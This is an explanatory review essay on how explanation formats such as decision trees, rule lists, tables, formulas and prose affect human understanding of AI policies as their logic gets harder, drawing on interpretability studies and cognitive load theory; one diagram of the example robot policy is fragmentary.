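# Does the format of a model explanation matter once the underlying logic gets complex?

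## What are the formats, and how is understanding tested?

Explainable AI research tries to explain how AI systems work in terms people can follow. Some of it looks at single decisions, such as why a bank's model turned down one applicant. Other work covers the general rule a system follows and how to present it, whether as a diagram, list, table, formula or paragraph.

A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action an agent takes in each situation. A *plan* is a sequence or partial order of actions, such as collecting a parcel and then taking it to the dock, meant to reach a goal from one starting situation. Classification rules learned from data, such as rules for granting credit, are like policies but assign a label instead of an action.

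Many policies come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. The finished policy is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read it directly. A common workaround, which Ringer and Tokic (2026) use in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, is to let the trained network act, record many situations and the action it chose in each, and fit a decision tree to the record. They allowed the tree up to 1,024 end points before pruning, and a tree of that size is explicit but not easy to understand.

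Reading a policy lets people look for failures that no test covered. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that for complex tasks nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail, and that its designers may have trained it on a proxy for the goal they care about. They see no need for interpretability when a system's mistakes do little harm, or when it has been in use long enough that people already trust it.

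### One policy in several formats

Take a warehouse robot. It stops if a person is near; otherwise it charges if its battery is low; otherwise it delivers if it is carrying a load; otherwise it fetches one. As a *decision tree*, a branching diagram of tests in which each path ends in one decision, the policy looks like this:

```
Person near?
├─ yes: STOP
└─ no:  Battery low?
        ├─ yes: CHARGE
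        └─ no:  Carrying a load?
                ├─ yes: DELIVER
                └─ no:  FETCH
```

A *rule list* holds if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies decides:

1. If a person is near, stop.
2. Otherwise, if the battery is low, charge.
3. Otherwise, if the robot is carrying a load, deliver it.
4. Otherwise, fetch a load.

In *Learning Decision Lists*, Rivest (1987) proved that lists whose conditions join at most *k* tests can express every decision tree that is *k* tests deep, as well as other functions. So every decision tree has an equivalent list. The order of the rules is part of the list's meaning, though, since Rule 4 on its own would send the robot to fetch at any time.

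Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, drop the order. A *decision set* consists of independent if-then rules, so each one has to state its conditions in full: if no person is near, the battery is not low and the robot is carrying a load, deliver. A *decision table* lays out the same conditions as a grid:

| Person near? | Battery low? | Carrying a load? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
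| yes | either | either | stop |
| no | yes | either | charge |
| no | no | yes | deliver |
| no | no | no | fetch |

A *decision graph* is a decision tree in which identical subtrees merge, so that paths can rejoin. The tree above has nothing to merge, since each action appears once. But suppose the designer tests the battery first. The question about people then has to appear on both branches, and so does the action "stop". The graph draws that action once:

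One format is a decision tree, in which the answer to each question leads to another question or an action. In one example, the first question is whether the battery is low, and the second is whether a person is near. If a person is near, the action is STOP, whatever the battery level. If no one is near, a low battery leads to CHARGE, and a battery that isn't low leads to a third question, whether a load is being carried.


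/        \
                                      yes         no
                                      /            \
                                  DELIVER         FETCH
```

In a logical *formula*, the condition for delivering is ¬person ∧ ¬low ∧ load, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Each of the other actions needs its own line. Formulas can also restrict behaviour over time. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) uses signal temporal logic, a notation in which G means "throughout this interval" and F means "at some point in this interval". A designer could use it to require that, throughout the next minute, the robot stands still whenever a person is near.

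The last format is *prose*. The robot stops whenever a person is near. When nobody is near, it goes to charge if its battery is low. With enough charge, it delivers any load it is carrying, or fetches one if it has none.

Three yes-or-no conditions make eight possible situations. The formats are equivalent in the sense that every version of the policy leads to the same action in all eight, although equivalent versions of a larger policy can differ greatly in length.

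### Three things to ask a reader

Doshi-Velez and Kim described two of the standard tests. In *forward simulation*, a person sees the explanation and a case and predicts what the system will do, whether or not the system is right to do it. For example, if nobody is near the robot, its battery is low and it is carrying a load, the correct prediction is that it will charge. The person can work this out from two checks along one path, without considering the load.

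In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the decision and works out what change to the case would alter it. For example, they might be asked what single change would make the robot deliver, starting from the same state. To answer that the battery would have to be charged, they have to find the branch that ends in "deliver" and compare its conditions with the present ones. No single change would make the robot fetch, because the battery and the load would both have to differ.

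Studies pose the counterfactual question in different ways. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked people to pick one attribute and change it just enough to flip the AI's answer. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people the change and asked only whether it would alter the verdict on a recommendation, which amounts to checking the rules twice. Even this easier version took people roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, depending on the experiment, and produced more errors. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also found that their 340 participants were less accurate on counterfactual questions than on forward ones.

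*Validation* means judging whether everything a policy or specification allows is acceptable. For the robot, one question is whether it ever moves while a person is near. It doesn't, but to be sure of that, the reader has to check all four branches and confirm that the robot charges, delivers and fetches only when no person is near. The policy fails a second requirement, that the robot always charges when its battery is low, because the robot stops whenever a person is near, and its battery could run out if the person stays. A reader can reject a policy after finding one bad branch but has to check every branch before approving it, so a reader who skips some will tend to approve policies they should reject.

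Siu and colleagues built their experiment around validation. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of constraints on what one team's agents could do. The constraints counted as valid only if every plan that satisfied them won the game. Lage and colleagues' verification task has a similar name but concerns one recommendation in one case.

As a tree grows, the work of validation increases much faster than the work of forward simulation. A balanced tree with 1,024 end points, the limit that Ringer and Tokic set, has ten tests on each path. Forward simulation requires only those ten tests, while validation can require checking all 1,024 paths unless the reader can rule out whole regions at once. Good scores on forward simulation are therefore weak evidence that anyone could safely approve the same policy.

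Correct answers can also be weak evidence of understanding. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) asked people to infer an agent's action in Atari games from a readable version of its policy. One path in a tree for Ms. Pac-Man checks in turn whether Feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, Feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, and Feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, and ends in action 7. Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow that path without learning anything more about how the agent plays.

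Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found a similar result with a different kind of explanation. Participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify a curve, given a heatmap of the part that determined the classification. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 people got at least 80% of the predictions right. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of the 23 named the right one, while nine named a wrong one and two reported none. An abstract pattern in a curve is hard to put into words, so some of the nine may have understood more than they could write down.

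### Measured and reported understanding

The literature uses the word "interpretable" to cover both readers' performance, measured by accuracy and response time, and their subjective ratings of ease, confidence and preference. These two kinds of evidence often conflict.

Baer and colleagues asked their 200 participants whether they understood how the AI worked. In the group with the least accurate heatmaps, 37% agreed that they did, though the group's predictions were right only 53% of the time and guessing would have given 50%. Across all groups, the ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.24 or less. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested heatmaps on images with 455 people, whose mean accuracy was 51% and mean confidence was 73%. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment were almost as confident when wrong as when right, with a statistically detectable but tiny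 difference of 0.09 standard deviations. Preference can also mislead. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) reports that people in a self-driving simulation rated explanations in ordinary language as more useful but performed better with a tree.

Self-report has some value. Lage and colleagues found that difficulty ratings largely followed response time, although they note that their online workers earned more per hour by finishing fast and may have disliked slow questions for that reason. In Baer and colleagues' study, the correlations rose to between 0.28 and 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct. Ratings seem to carry some information when the explanation is good, but that is little help to someone who doesn't yet know whether the explanation is good.

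The objective measures can also mislead. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. More complex rules slowed participants down but had no clear effect on their accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would have made complexity seem harmless.

### Counting complexity

To ask whether format matters when the logic is hard, researchers need some measure of "hard". These are the usual ones, with the robot's values:

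| Measure | What it counts | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, lines or end points | separate cases | 4 |
| Depth | the most tests on one path | 3 |
| Symbols | every term and operator, repeats included | 7 in the formula for delivering |
| Distinct concepts | different things the reader must know | 3 conditions and 4 actions |

Siu and colleagues measured complexity by nesting depth (2 to 4 in their specifications) and symbol count (17 to 49). Lage and colleagues varied the number of lines (2 to 10), the number of terms in each outcome, how often a condition recurred, and the number of newly defined concepts. A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, sometimes under its own name. For example, the robot's designer might define "free" to mean that no person is near and the battery is not low.

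Concepts are the hardest to count because the count depends on the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks, and note that experts group information differently from newcomers. Chunks matter because a person can hold and combine only a small amount of information in working memory while thinking.

Other measures don't involve human readers. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose using the time and memory a computer needs to run a policy as a proxy for how easily a person could simulate it. Ringer and Tokic count end points, arguing that the number does not depend on syntax. But it does depend on the order of the tests. The robot's tree has four end points with the person test at the top and five with the battery test there, even though the robot behaves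 the same way in both cases. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one, and that only studies with people can settle which counts are worth using.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of formats has to hold the content constant, so that readers can work out the same answers from every version. Suppose one group of readers gets the robot's tree and another gets the sentence "The robot puts people first, then its battery, then its work," which leaves out how the robot chooses between delivering and fetching. If the group with the tree does better, that may be only because the tree contains more information.

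Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, tried to give each format the same information. Their 213 participants tuned a virtual egg cooker using a program's recommendations. Some got no explanation, and others got a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text about which settings to adjust. GPT-4 wrote the text from the same output as the rules, following a fixed template, and the researchers checked it by hand. All three formats helped, and none beat the others. The match was still imperfect, because the lengths of the bars showed how much each setting mattered, which rules can't easily convey. There were also at most five settings to adjust, so the result has little bearing on complex logic.

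A healthcare study, *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), tests content by comparing explanations from two methods, and format by presenting one method's explanations in two formats. To find out whether format still matters as logic gets harder, an experiment also has to vary the amount of logic. Lage and colleagues varied the amount of logic but used only decision sets. Siu and colleagues varied both, showing specifications of different sizes as formulas, as indented English and as trees.

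Testing understanding is also harder when the explanation only approximates the system. *Fidelity* is the degree to which the two agree, for instance the share of cases in which a tree and the network it approximates choose the same action. Suppose the robot actually runs on a network that delivers first when the dock is close, even on a low battery, and the four-line policy omits this exception. A reader who answers "charge" for a loaded robot with a low battery beside the dock has applied the policy correctly but mispredicted the robot. Bin Rawshan and colleagues distinguish the AI's output, ŷ, from the explanation's output, ỹ. The reader's answer here matches ỹ but not ŷ.

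The two kinds of error compound. If the tree agrees with the network in 90% of cases, a reader applies the tree correctly in 90% of cases, and the errors are independent, then the reader predicts the network's output correctly in about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, or slightly more because two errors occasionally cancel out. If an experimenter scores answers against the network, and the tree fits the network more closely than the rule list does, the experimenter will credit the tree format with an advantage that came from the closer fit.

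Baer and colleagues shifted their heatmaps away from the true region to measure how infidelity affects forward simulation accuracy. Accuracy was 69% with full overlap, 63% at 85% overlap, 54% at 70% and 53% at 55%. The evidence for the first drop was inconclusive, but most of the benefit had gone by 70% overlap. Even with a perfectly faithful explanation, readers got nearly a third of the cases wrong.

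With real policies, the loss varies by task. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the network trained by reinforcement learning earned a reward of 8,898, compared with 5,023 for the tree that Ringer and Tokic fitted to it. On several simpler tasks, the two scored about the same. Equal reward does not prove fidelity, since two policies can score alike while acting differently. In one lunar-landing task, the tree outscored its network by 233 to 149, so it almost certainly wasn't an exact copy. Fidelity to the network stops mattering if an operator runs the tree in its place, though the operator then has to accept any loss of reward. The problem did not arise for Lage and colleagues, who wrote their rules by hand rather than deriving them from a network.

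## What does cognitive load theory predict as the logic gets harder?

Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller and other educational psychologists have developed since the 1980s, starts from the fact that people can think about only a few new things at once. Poor presentation uses up some of that capacity, and whether this does any harm depends on how much the material itself needs. The theory therefore predicts that a poor format is more likely to do harm as the material gets harder. However, Sweller and his colleagues had lessons in algebra and geometry in mind, not explanations of AI systems.

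### How much can a reader keep in mind?

The best-known estimate of the size of working memory comes from George Miller, who in 1956 summarised evidence that people can remember about seven chunks. A *chunk* is several pieces of information that a person handles as one unit, as most readers handle "dog" as one word rather than three letters. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that Miller meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the real limit is three to five chunks.

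People can remember more items than they can reason with at once. Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas (1998) put the limit at two or three items when people have to organise, contrast or compare them, because relating items to each other also takes up capacity.

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested something closer to complex logic by asking people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, sending the warehouse robot to charge early might save time only when the warehouse is quiet, which is a two-way interaction. If that is true of old robots but not of new ones, the interaction is three-way. The researchers chose interactions because people can't easily split them into smaller problems. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions,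 and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The researchers concluded that four variables is about the limit of what people can process.

People past their limit may carry on without saying so. Halford warned in the University of Queensland's announcement of the results (2005) that a worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task, leave out parts of it and make the wrong decision. Someone reviewing the robot's policy might confirm that it stops for people and that it charges when its battery is low, but not check what happens when both conditions hold. Participants' confidence did fall along with their performance, so they had some sense that they were struggling.

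### Intrinsic and extraneous load

*Element interactivity* is the number of pieces of information a person has to consider together to understand something. Paas, Renkl and Sweller illustrate it with photo-editing software in *Cognitive Load Theory and Instructional Design*. Someone can learn the 12 function keys one at a time, but adjusting a picture is harder because its colour tones, darkness and contrast affect each other.

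A task can be long without being complex. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, point out that learning the symbols of the periodic table is difficult because there are so many, but each symbol puts little load on working memory. Similarly, a policy of 200 unrelated rules could be tedious to read but easier to understand, rule by rule, than one with ten rules that override each other.

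*Intrinsic load* is the mental effort due to the material itself, given what the reader already knows. *Extraneous load* is the effort due to its presentation. Paas and colleagues give the example of an explanation in which Part A refers to Part B without making clear where Part B is. If one of the robot's rules uses the word "free" and the definition is on another page, the reader has to keep the rule in mind while looking for the definition.

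Chen and colleagues count the elements a learner has to deal with in two versions of the same geometry example. When the solution steps are printed apart from the diagram, the learner has to search for each angle the text names, and the count is about eight. Printing each step at the right place on the diagram cuts that to perhaps two.

### Why format should matter most in the middle

Paas and colleagues treat the two loads as additive, so a learner copes as long as their sum stays within working memory. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader has a capacity of 10 units of effort, of which a good format uses 2 and a bad one uses 5. These numbers are invented, and the units are not chunks.

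| Intrinsic load | Total with good format | Total with bad format | Which format fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | both |
| 6 | 8 | 11 | only the good one |
| 12 | 14 | 17 | neither |

When the logic is easy, readers have enough spare capacity to cope with a bad format. At an intrinsic load of 6, whether they cope depends on the format. At 12, they are overloaded even with a good format. The theory therefore predicts that a good format helps most when the logic is moderately difficult.

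The good format fits up to an intrinsic load of 8 and the bad one up to 5, so the choice between them matters only for loads above 5 and up to 8. That band is 3 units wide, which is the difference in the load each format adds. If the bad format added only 2.5 units, the band would be half a unit wide, and an experiment with a few levels of complexity could easily miss it.

A real reader's chance of success falls gradually as the logic gets harder. Suppose the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−s), where *s* is the reader's spare capacity, which is negative if the reader is overloaded. The good format then beats the bad one by 99% to 88% on the easy logic, 88% to 27% in the middle, and 2% to 0.1% on the hardest. The advantage is still largest in the middle, but it now rises and falls gradually.

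Cognitive load theorists have mostly written about the range in which format matters more as the material gets harder. Paas and colleagues state that designs that reduce load work mainly when element interactivity is high and have little or no effect when it is low. Chen and colleagues cite four experiments in which Sweller and Chandler (1994) taught people to use computer programs. Splitting information between places, or giving it twice, harmed learning a lot when the material had high element interactivity but did not harm it when interactivity was low.

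The falling side follows from the same addition, but it has had less attention. Paas and colleagues say that for very complex material a teacher may have to leave out some of the interacting elements at first, though this gives learners a shallower understanding. Sweller, Pollock and Chandler (2002), in *Assimilating complex information*, developed a version of this in four experiments. Learners first studied the elements one at a time, in isolation, and dealt with the interactions later. For a policy past the limit, the equivalent would be to simplify it or explain it in stages. Both reduce how much logic the reader faces at once, which a new layout for the whole policy doesn't do.

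### Reading with the page in front of you

A reader usually has the policy on paper or on a screen, which works as external memory, so the load that matters is what they have to hold in mind at any one moment. The arithmetic above instead counts the whole policy, as if the reader had to keep all of it in mind.

de Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, makes this point about the theory as a whole. People who aren't short of time can do the parts of a task in sequence, and they write down intermediate results. Experiments on cognitive load hardly ever allow that, and de Jong argues that many of them create an artificial time pressure. Cognitive load theorists accept part of this. By Chen and colleagues' count, a novice who wants to understand how to solve *a*/*b* = *c* for *a* has to process 28 interacting elements, far more than anyone can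 hold. Yet a student with a worked example can look at a few of them at a time and ignore the others, because the steps are already on the page.

Forward simulation with a decision tree is much like following a worked example. At each branch the reader needs about three things: the question, the relevant fact about the case and their place in the tree, which they can mark with a finger. This is true whether the tree has four end points or 1,024. The larger tree takes more steps, so it should take longer, but it need not bring the reader closer to overload. This fits the finding by Lage and colleagues that more complex rules slowed people down without clearly making them less accurate. Because the reader handles one test at a time, Halford's limit of four variables doesn't apply to someone following a path with ten tests, although it may well apply if they try to say how the ten conditions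 jointly affect the robot's behaviour.

Counterfactual simulation requires more, since the reader has to keep two paths in mind. The load of validation depends on the requirement. To check that the robot never moves while a person is near, a reader can take one branch at a time. With a large tree, this is like learning the periodic table, which is long but involves little interaction between the parts. The reader can still fail without being overloaded, because small errors add up. If a reader judges each branch correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability of getting every branch right is about 90% for ten branches and about one in 30,000 for 1,024. Even at 99.9% per branch, the probability for 1,024 branches is only 36%.

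For other requirements, checking branches one at a time doesn't help much, because the elements interact. Whether the robot could run out of power, for example, depends on how several rules combine over time, so no single branch contains the answer.

So each task should have its own hump. Forward simulation may stay on the easy side for any policy anyone would realistically print, while a question about how the whole policy behaves over time may be past the limit for even a fairly small policy. An experiment that finds no effect of format on forward simulation can't settle whether format affects validation.

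Formats also differ in how well they serve as external memory. In the robot example, the decision tree's path to "fetch" and the decision set's matching rule both show every condition for that action. A reader of the rule list has to work out those conditions from the three lines above "fetch".

Time pressure removes much of the benefit of having an explanation in writing. de Jong accepts that cognitive load theory applies to tasks like flying a fighter plane, where people can't pause, go back or make notes. An operator who has seconds to decide whether to override the robot is closer to the pilot than to an auditor who has an afternoon to study the same tree and make notes.

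### Readers who already know the material

Chen and colleagues count 28 elements in *a*/*b* = *c* for a novice but 1 for an expert, because the expert recalls the whole solution as a single unit. *Cognitive Load Theory and Complex Learning* attributes expertise to stored patterns of this kind, called schemas, rather than to an ability to reason with many unorganised elements.

The same policy can therefore fall at different points on the hump for different people. In the invented numbers, a policy might have an intrinsic load of 12 for a visitor to the warehouse, 6 for a new technician and 3 for the engineer who built the robot. A good format would make a large difference only to the technician. A study may find no effect of format if it tests only visitors, who would struggle with the policy in any format, or only engineers, who would understand it in any format.

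De Jong notes that people who know the conventions of a type of material find it less work to process, and that some researchers give participants a practice session to remove the load of an unfamiliar interface. Most people have used a table, but far fewer have read a formula with ∧ and ¬, so comparing the two without training partly measures how well participants already knew each format.

The format that works better for novices sometimes works worse for experts, which researchers call the *expertise reversal effect*. Suppose each line of a formula has a sentence beside it that explains the symbols. A novice needs the sentence, but an expert gains nothing from it and has to either read it or deliberately ignore it. Chen and colleagues give the example of worked solutions, which help novices by sparing them trial and error. Experts need little trial and error to solve the problem, so the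 advantage can disappear or reverse.

The simple sum of loads explains why the advantage disappears. It doesn't explain the reversal as well, because an expert who finds the material easy should have plenty of capacity for an unnecessary sentence, so something else probably contributes. *When instructional guidance is needed* reports an experiment in which Year 6 pupils learned geometry. More guidance helped with material high in element interactivity, and less guidance was better with material low in it. Less guidance may have been better there because people remember an answer better if they have had to work it out. That would matter for teaching someone a policy, but less for a reader who can look at the policy whenever they need it.

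### Can anyone test the theory?

de Jong doesn't dispute that working memory is limited. His doubts are about the division into types of load. The version of the theory that he reviewed had a third type, *germane load*, which is the effort that goes into learning itself. If learners report more effort and do better, a researcher can call the extra effort germane. If they report more effort and do worse, the researcher can call it extraneous. de Jong concludes that almost any result fits the theory after the fact, which makes it hard or even impossible to falsify.

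Better measurement would help, but researchers usually measure load with a single question about effort or difficulty, and the answers don't have a fixed meaning. De Jong compares two studies that used seven-point scales. The best-performing group in one reported a load of about 3, while the worst-performing group in the other reported 2.5. Nobody knows what score corresponds to overload, so every group in an experiment could be overloaded, or none. Without a known limit, a researcher can't say in advance whether a policy with 20 rules is on the rising side of the hump, at the top or on the far side.

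The number of interacting elements may not capture intrinsic difficulty either. De Jong cites an experiment on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. Children found it considerably harder when the goal was to end with disks on every peg than when it was to end with all of them on one peg, although both versions took the same number of moves. He also lists conflicting information and uncertain relations as sources of difficulty. Rules with exceptions and negations could be hard for similar reasons, regardless of how many elements they contain.

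Sweller (2010), in *Element Interactivity and Intrinsic, Extraneous, and Germane Cognitive Load*, in effect replied by using element interactivity as the unit for every kind of load. On his account, it is the main source of extraneous load as well as intrinsic load. The eight elements of the split geometry layout are of the same kind as the elements of the geometry, so it makes sense to add them together. Later versions of the theory also define germane load as the working memory a learner devotes to learning, rather than as a separate amount of load, which gives researchers less freedom to relabel a result.

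Chen and colleagues add that researchers can count the elements before an experiment instead of inferring the load from the scores. This is the most useful reply because a prediction made in advance can turn out wrong. They concede that the counts are estimates, since nobody can measure exactly what a learner already knows. They also concede that most of the examples come from well-structured subjects such as mathematics. They think this matters little as long as experiments compare very large differences.

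Element counts may be good enough to show that format matters more for complex material than for simple. They are less useful for finding the level of complexity at which format matters most, because they depend on how finely the researcher divides the material. Chen and colleagues find 28 elements in one short equation and "at least 16" in a long paragraph about a genetic syndrome. Both numbers are far above any estimate of working memory capacity, yet people learn algebra and read medical paragraphs. They presumably take in a little at a time, and the counts don't show how much they take in at once.

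### Experiments that vary both

In *Challenging the notion of a general disfluency effect*, Beege, Mengelkamp and Nebel (2025) varied format and element interactivity independently in two experiments. The formats differed in legibility. Some participants got the material in clear Arial, while others got a version that the researchers had printed and scanned repeatedly until it was harder to read.

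In the first experiment, 76 students read a text about ecological communities. The version with low element interactivity used short sentences with about 1.5 elements each, and the high version used long sentences with about 3.7. In the second, 74 students studied a concept map of genetics, a diagram of boxes and links. The low version grouped related information in a few boxes, and the high version spread it over many linked boxes with one element each. The scores below are averages on a test of what the students remembered.

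| Material | Element interactivity | Clear print | Degraded print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (maximum 51) | low | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| Text | high | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| Concept map (maximum 43) | low | 29.1 | 38.3 |
| Concept map | high | 29.7 | 27.2 |

The researchers had expected degraded print to help students with the easier versions, by making them read more carefully, and to hurt them with the harder ones. It helped with the easier versions in both experiments, but the researchers detected no harm with the harder ones. Students with degraded print also spent longer on the material, so their better memory came with extra study time.

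These results don't show a hump. Format mattered on the easier material, where the worse format produced better results. On the harder material it made no clear difference, which a cognitive load theorist could explain by saying that the students were not yet near their limit, or that they were already past it. Beege and colleagues suggest that the change in element interactivity may have been too weak, or that the print wasn't bad enough to overwhelm anyone. Their data support the first suggestion, because students who read clear print remembered almost the same amount from the low- and high-interactivity versions in both experiments. Still, this is the kind of after-the-fact explanation that de Jong complained about.

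It isn't clear that the experiments varied intrinsic load, because the content was the same in both versions and only the sentences or boxes changed. De Jong had criticised an earlier study for using sentence complexity to raise intrinsic load, since sentence complexity seems to be a matter of presentation. Beege and colleagues defend the method with Sweller's argument that element interactivity underlies both intrinsic and extraneous load. In the concept map experiment, however, students rated the version meant to have higher intrinsic load as harder to work with, but not as more complex in itself. This suggests that cutting information into very small boxes can make a diagram more work to read, which matters to anyone who draws policies as diagrams.

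In *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 146 students text and graphics either separately or together, at a large or small size. Neither layout nor size affected what the students remembered, what they understood or how much extraneous load they reported. Earlier research had found that separating text and graphics tends to hurt learning when the material is complex and learners have little expertise or working memory capacity. The material may have been too easy for these students, or the split-attention effect may be less reliable than the theory implies.

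Overall scores can help separate such explanations. If nearly everyone answers correctly in every format, the logic was probably too easy for format to matter, and if nearly everyone is guessing, it was probably too hard. Two levels of complexity can show that the effect of format changes, but it takes at least three to show it rising and then falling. The reader's task also has to stay the same at every level, because changing it could move the limit and look like an effect of complexity.

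## Do diagrams and tables beat prose for conditional rules?

Much of the extra effort a bad format causes is spent searching for information. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, compared how much searching it takes to solve the same problem from sentences and from a diagram. They specified a computer model of a problem solver and counted its steps with each version, but didn't test human readers.

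Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. A phone book sorted by name and one sorted by number are informationally equivalent, but only the second makes it easy to find out who called from a given number. The robot's tree, rule list and table are informationally equivalent too. Whether they are computationally equivalent depends partly on which procedures the reader knows for drawing inferences from each.

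Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*, traces the idea to a 1970s argument among psychologists about whether people have image-like representations in their heads. Simon hoped to settle the argument by treating pictures and descriptions as different ways of storing the same data, as a programmer might. He and Larkin applied the idea to pictures and descriptions on paper.

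### How position on the page saves search

In Larkin and Simon's first example, two weights hang from ropes that run over and under three pulleys, and the solver has to find the ratio of the weights. Written as a list, the problem has 25 items, such as "weight W1" and "W1 hangs from rope Rp". The solution takes seven simple inferences, but each one needs several items from different parts of the list. Working through the list in order, the model checked items 138 times.

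With the diagram, the solver hardly had to search. It started at the first weight, moved along the rope to a pulley, and found each fact it needed either where it already was or at a neighbouring spot. It never had more than two places to go next, and wrong choices failed immediately. Both versions lead to the same answer, that the second weight is five times the first.

The first inference took 25 of the 138 checks. To conclude that a rope carries the whole weight, the model has to confirm that no other rope supports it. This requires checking every item in a list, but only the weight itself in a diagram. People reading rules often have to exclude other possibilities in the same way. A civil servant who finds the clause that seems to cover a late delivery still has to check that no other clause overrides it.

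Larkin and Simon thought that diagrams help even more with recognition. A sentence can describe a line crossing two parallel lines without mentioning any angles, but a drawing shows all eight. For a geometry problem with such lines, they estimated that finding one item in a list means checking about 24 others. A rule with ten conditions would then take about 240 checks. A diagram that groups those conditions in one or two places would take 24 to 48.

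These counts depend on what the model can do. It retrieves everything at one place in a diagram at once and can easily move to the next place, but it has to process a list item by item. Real readers can skim a list and remember roughly where on the page they saw something, so 138 checks against almost none exaggerates the difference for people. The model is better evidence of where the difference comes from than of how big it is.

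Policies don't have a natural layout as pulleys do, but Larkin and Simon argue that diagrams can still help. Their example is the economist's graph of supply and demand, where nothing corresponds to a real place. A tax on manufacturers moves the supply line up by the amount of the tax, and the reader can see that the new crossing point is higher by less than that, so the price rises by less than the tax.

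They also give two reasons why a diagram may not help. The person who draws it may not group the facts that readers use together, and readers may not know how to use it. They suggest that physics students who "refuse to draw diagrams" may never have learned to draw conclusions from them.

On this account, drawing the robot's rule list as a tree should make little difference to forward simulation, because the next rule to check is already on the next line. A diagram should help much more when readers often have to jump to rules elsewhere in the text. Tables should help too, and they count as diagrams under Larkin and Simon's definition because the meaning of each entry depends on its row and column.

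### Easy and hard questions about the same rules

Richard Mayer had run something close to a test of this in 1976. He gave 200 people the rules of a tournament among three teams, in which the results of the games decided which of the prizes A to F the organisers awarded. Some people got the rules as a list with jumps. In that form, the robot's policy would look like this:

```
1. If a person is near, go to 5.
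2. If the battery is low, go to 6.
3. If the robot is carrying a load, go to 7.
4. Fetch a load. End.
5. Stop. End.
6. Charge. End.
7. Deliver the load. End.
```

Other people got a shorter list with jumps, nested paragraphs built from "if", "then" and "else", or a table. Mayer also drew each of the four versions as a diagram, which made eight in all.

People understood the table best and the full list with jumps worst. The shorter list with jumps and the nested paragraphs fell in between and were about equal. The differences were larger on complex questions than on simple ones. Diagrams improved results for both lists but worsened them for the table.

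Whether a diagram helped depended on what it replaced, which is roughly what Larkin and Simon's account would predict. An arrow takes the reader straight to the next step, so the reader doesn't have to look for line 6. A table already puts its facts in useful positions, so redrawing it as a diagram saves no searching and may separate facts that were side by side. If the 200 people were split evenly, only 25 saw each version, so the near-tie between the shorter list and the nested paragraphs could easily hide a real difference.

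Mayer varied the complexity of the questions but kept the amount of logic the same by having everyone read about the same tournament. His result therefore supports the claim that format matters more for harder tasks, but it doesn't show whether format matters more for longer or more complicated rules.

In *A Comparison of Prose and Algorithms for Presenting Complex Instructions*, Holland and Rose varied the logic of the instructions. They used the kind found in public documents, where someone has to do something if certain conditions hold, and presented them as prose, lists and flowcharts. They expected "or", negation, nested conditions and ambiguous punctuation to cause trouble in prose.

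It is easy to write an ambiguous rule in prose. Suppose a form reads "Complete Part B if you are over 60 and retired or disabled." A disabled 40-year-old has to complete Part B if the sentence means "(over 60 and retired) or disabled", but not if it means "over 60 and (retired or disabled)". Anyone who turns the sentence into a flowchart has to choose one meaning. The flowchart is then clearer, but it also contains information that the sentence didn't, so part of its advantage would come from better content rather than the format.

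Holland and Rose found that people who had practised, with feedback on their answers, followed the lists and flowcharts more easily than the prose. The advantage generally appeared when the condition was logically complex. This is the most direct evidence in this older research that format matters more as the logic gets harder. Since both lists and flowcharts helped, some of the benefit evidently came from breaking the sentence into steps, which doesn't require a diagram.

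However, the result reversed drastically when people saw an instruction for the first time. They were then faster and more accurate with prose. Speed also depended on whether prose was compared with a list or a flowchart. Readers have had years of practice with sentences, but a flowchart may be new to them. A bank customer who gets a single explanation of a refused loan is much like a first-time reader of a flowchart, while a technician who reads robot policies every week has had practice with the format.

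Patricia Wright and Fraser Reid compared prose, short sentences, a flowchart and a table in 1973. Reviewing this literature in *Flowcharts, Swimlanes, and Timelines*, Passera (2018) reports that their flowchart suited complicated combinations of conditions. Tables led to more mistakes than flowcharts, so she recommends tables for simpler problems and for cases where speed matters more than accuracy. If that is right, the difficulty of the problem affects both which format is best and how much the choice matters.

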